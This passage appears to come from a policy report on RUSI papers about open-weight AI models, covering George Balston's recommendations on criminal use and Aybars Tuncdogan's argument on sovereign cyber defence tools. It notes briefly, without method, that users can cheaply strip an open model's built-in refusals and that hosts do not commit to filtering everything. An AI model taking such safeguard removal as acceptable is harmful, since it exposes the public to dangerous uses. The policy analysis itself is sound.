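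Hurel also complained that the public debate concentrated too much on closed models. Her own taskforce had left open-weight models out of its paper. Developers publish the weights of these models for anyone to download, so controlling access to the developers' own systems does not control the copies.

In September, RUSI published *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* by George Balston, who had sat on the taskforce for AVERI. He pointed out that a developer cannot recall or repair a model once others have copied it, and that users can cheaply remove its built-in refusals. Companies that host open models can add a separate filter for dangerous requests, but Balston found no public commitment to filter everything in the documentation of five prominent hosts.

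Balston acknowledged that most documented criminal use so far had involved closed models. Cost is still some obstacle to running the best open models privately. He estimated that renting the hardware for one released in July 2026 would cost at least £31,000 a month. He recommended that Britain clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before serious criminals use them routinely.

Open models can also make a country less dependent on foreign companies. Aybars Tuncdogan, a guest contributor from outside Sullivan's group, argued in RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* that Britain should use the best commercial AI tools for less sensitive cyber defence work and build its own on open-source software for classified material. Balston's proposal is compatible with this, since he wanted the police and government to prepare for criminal use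 and did not call for a ban.
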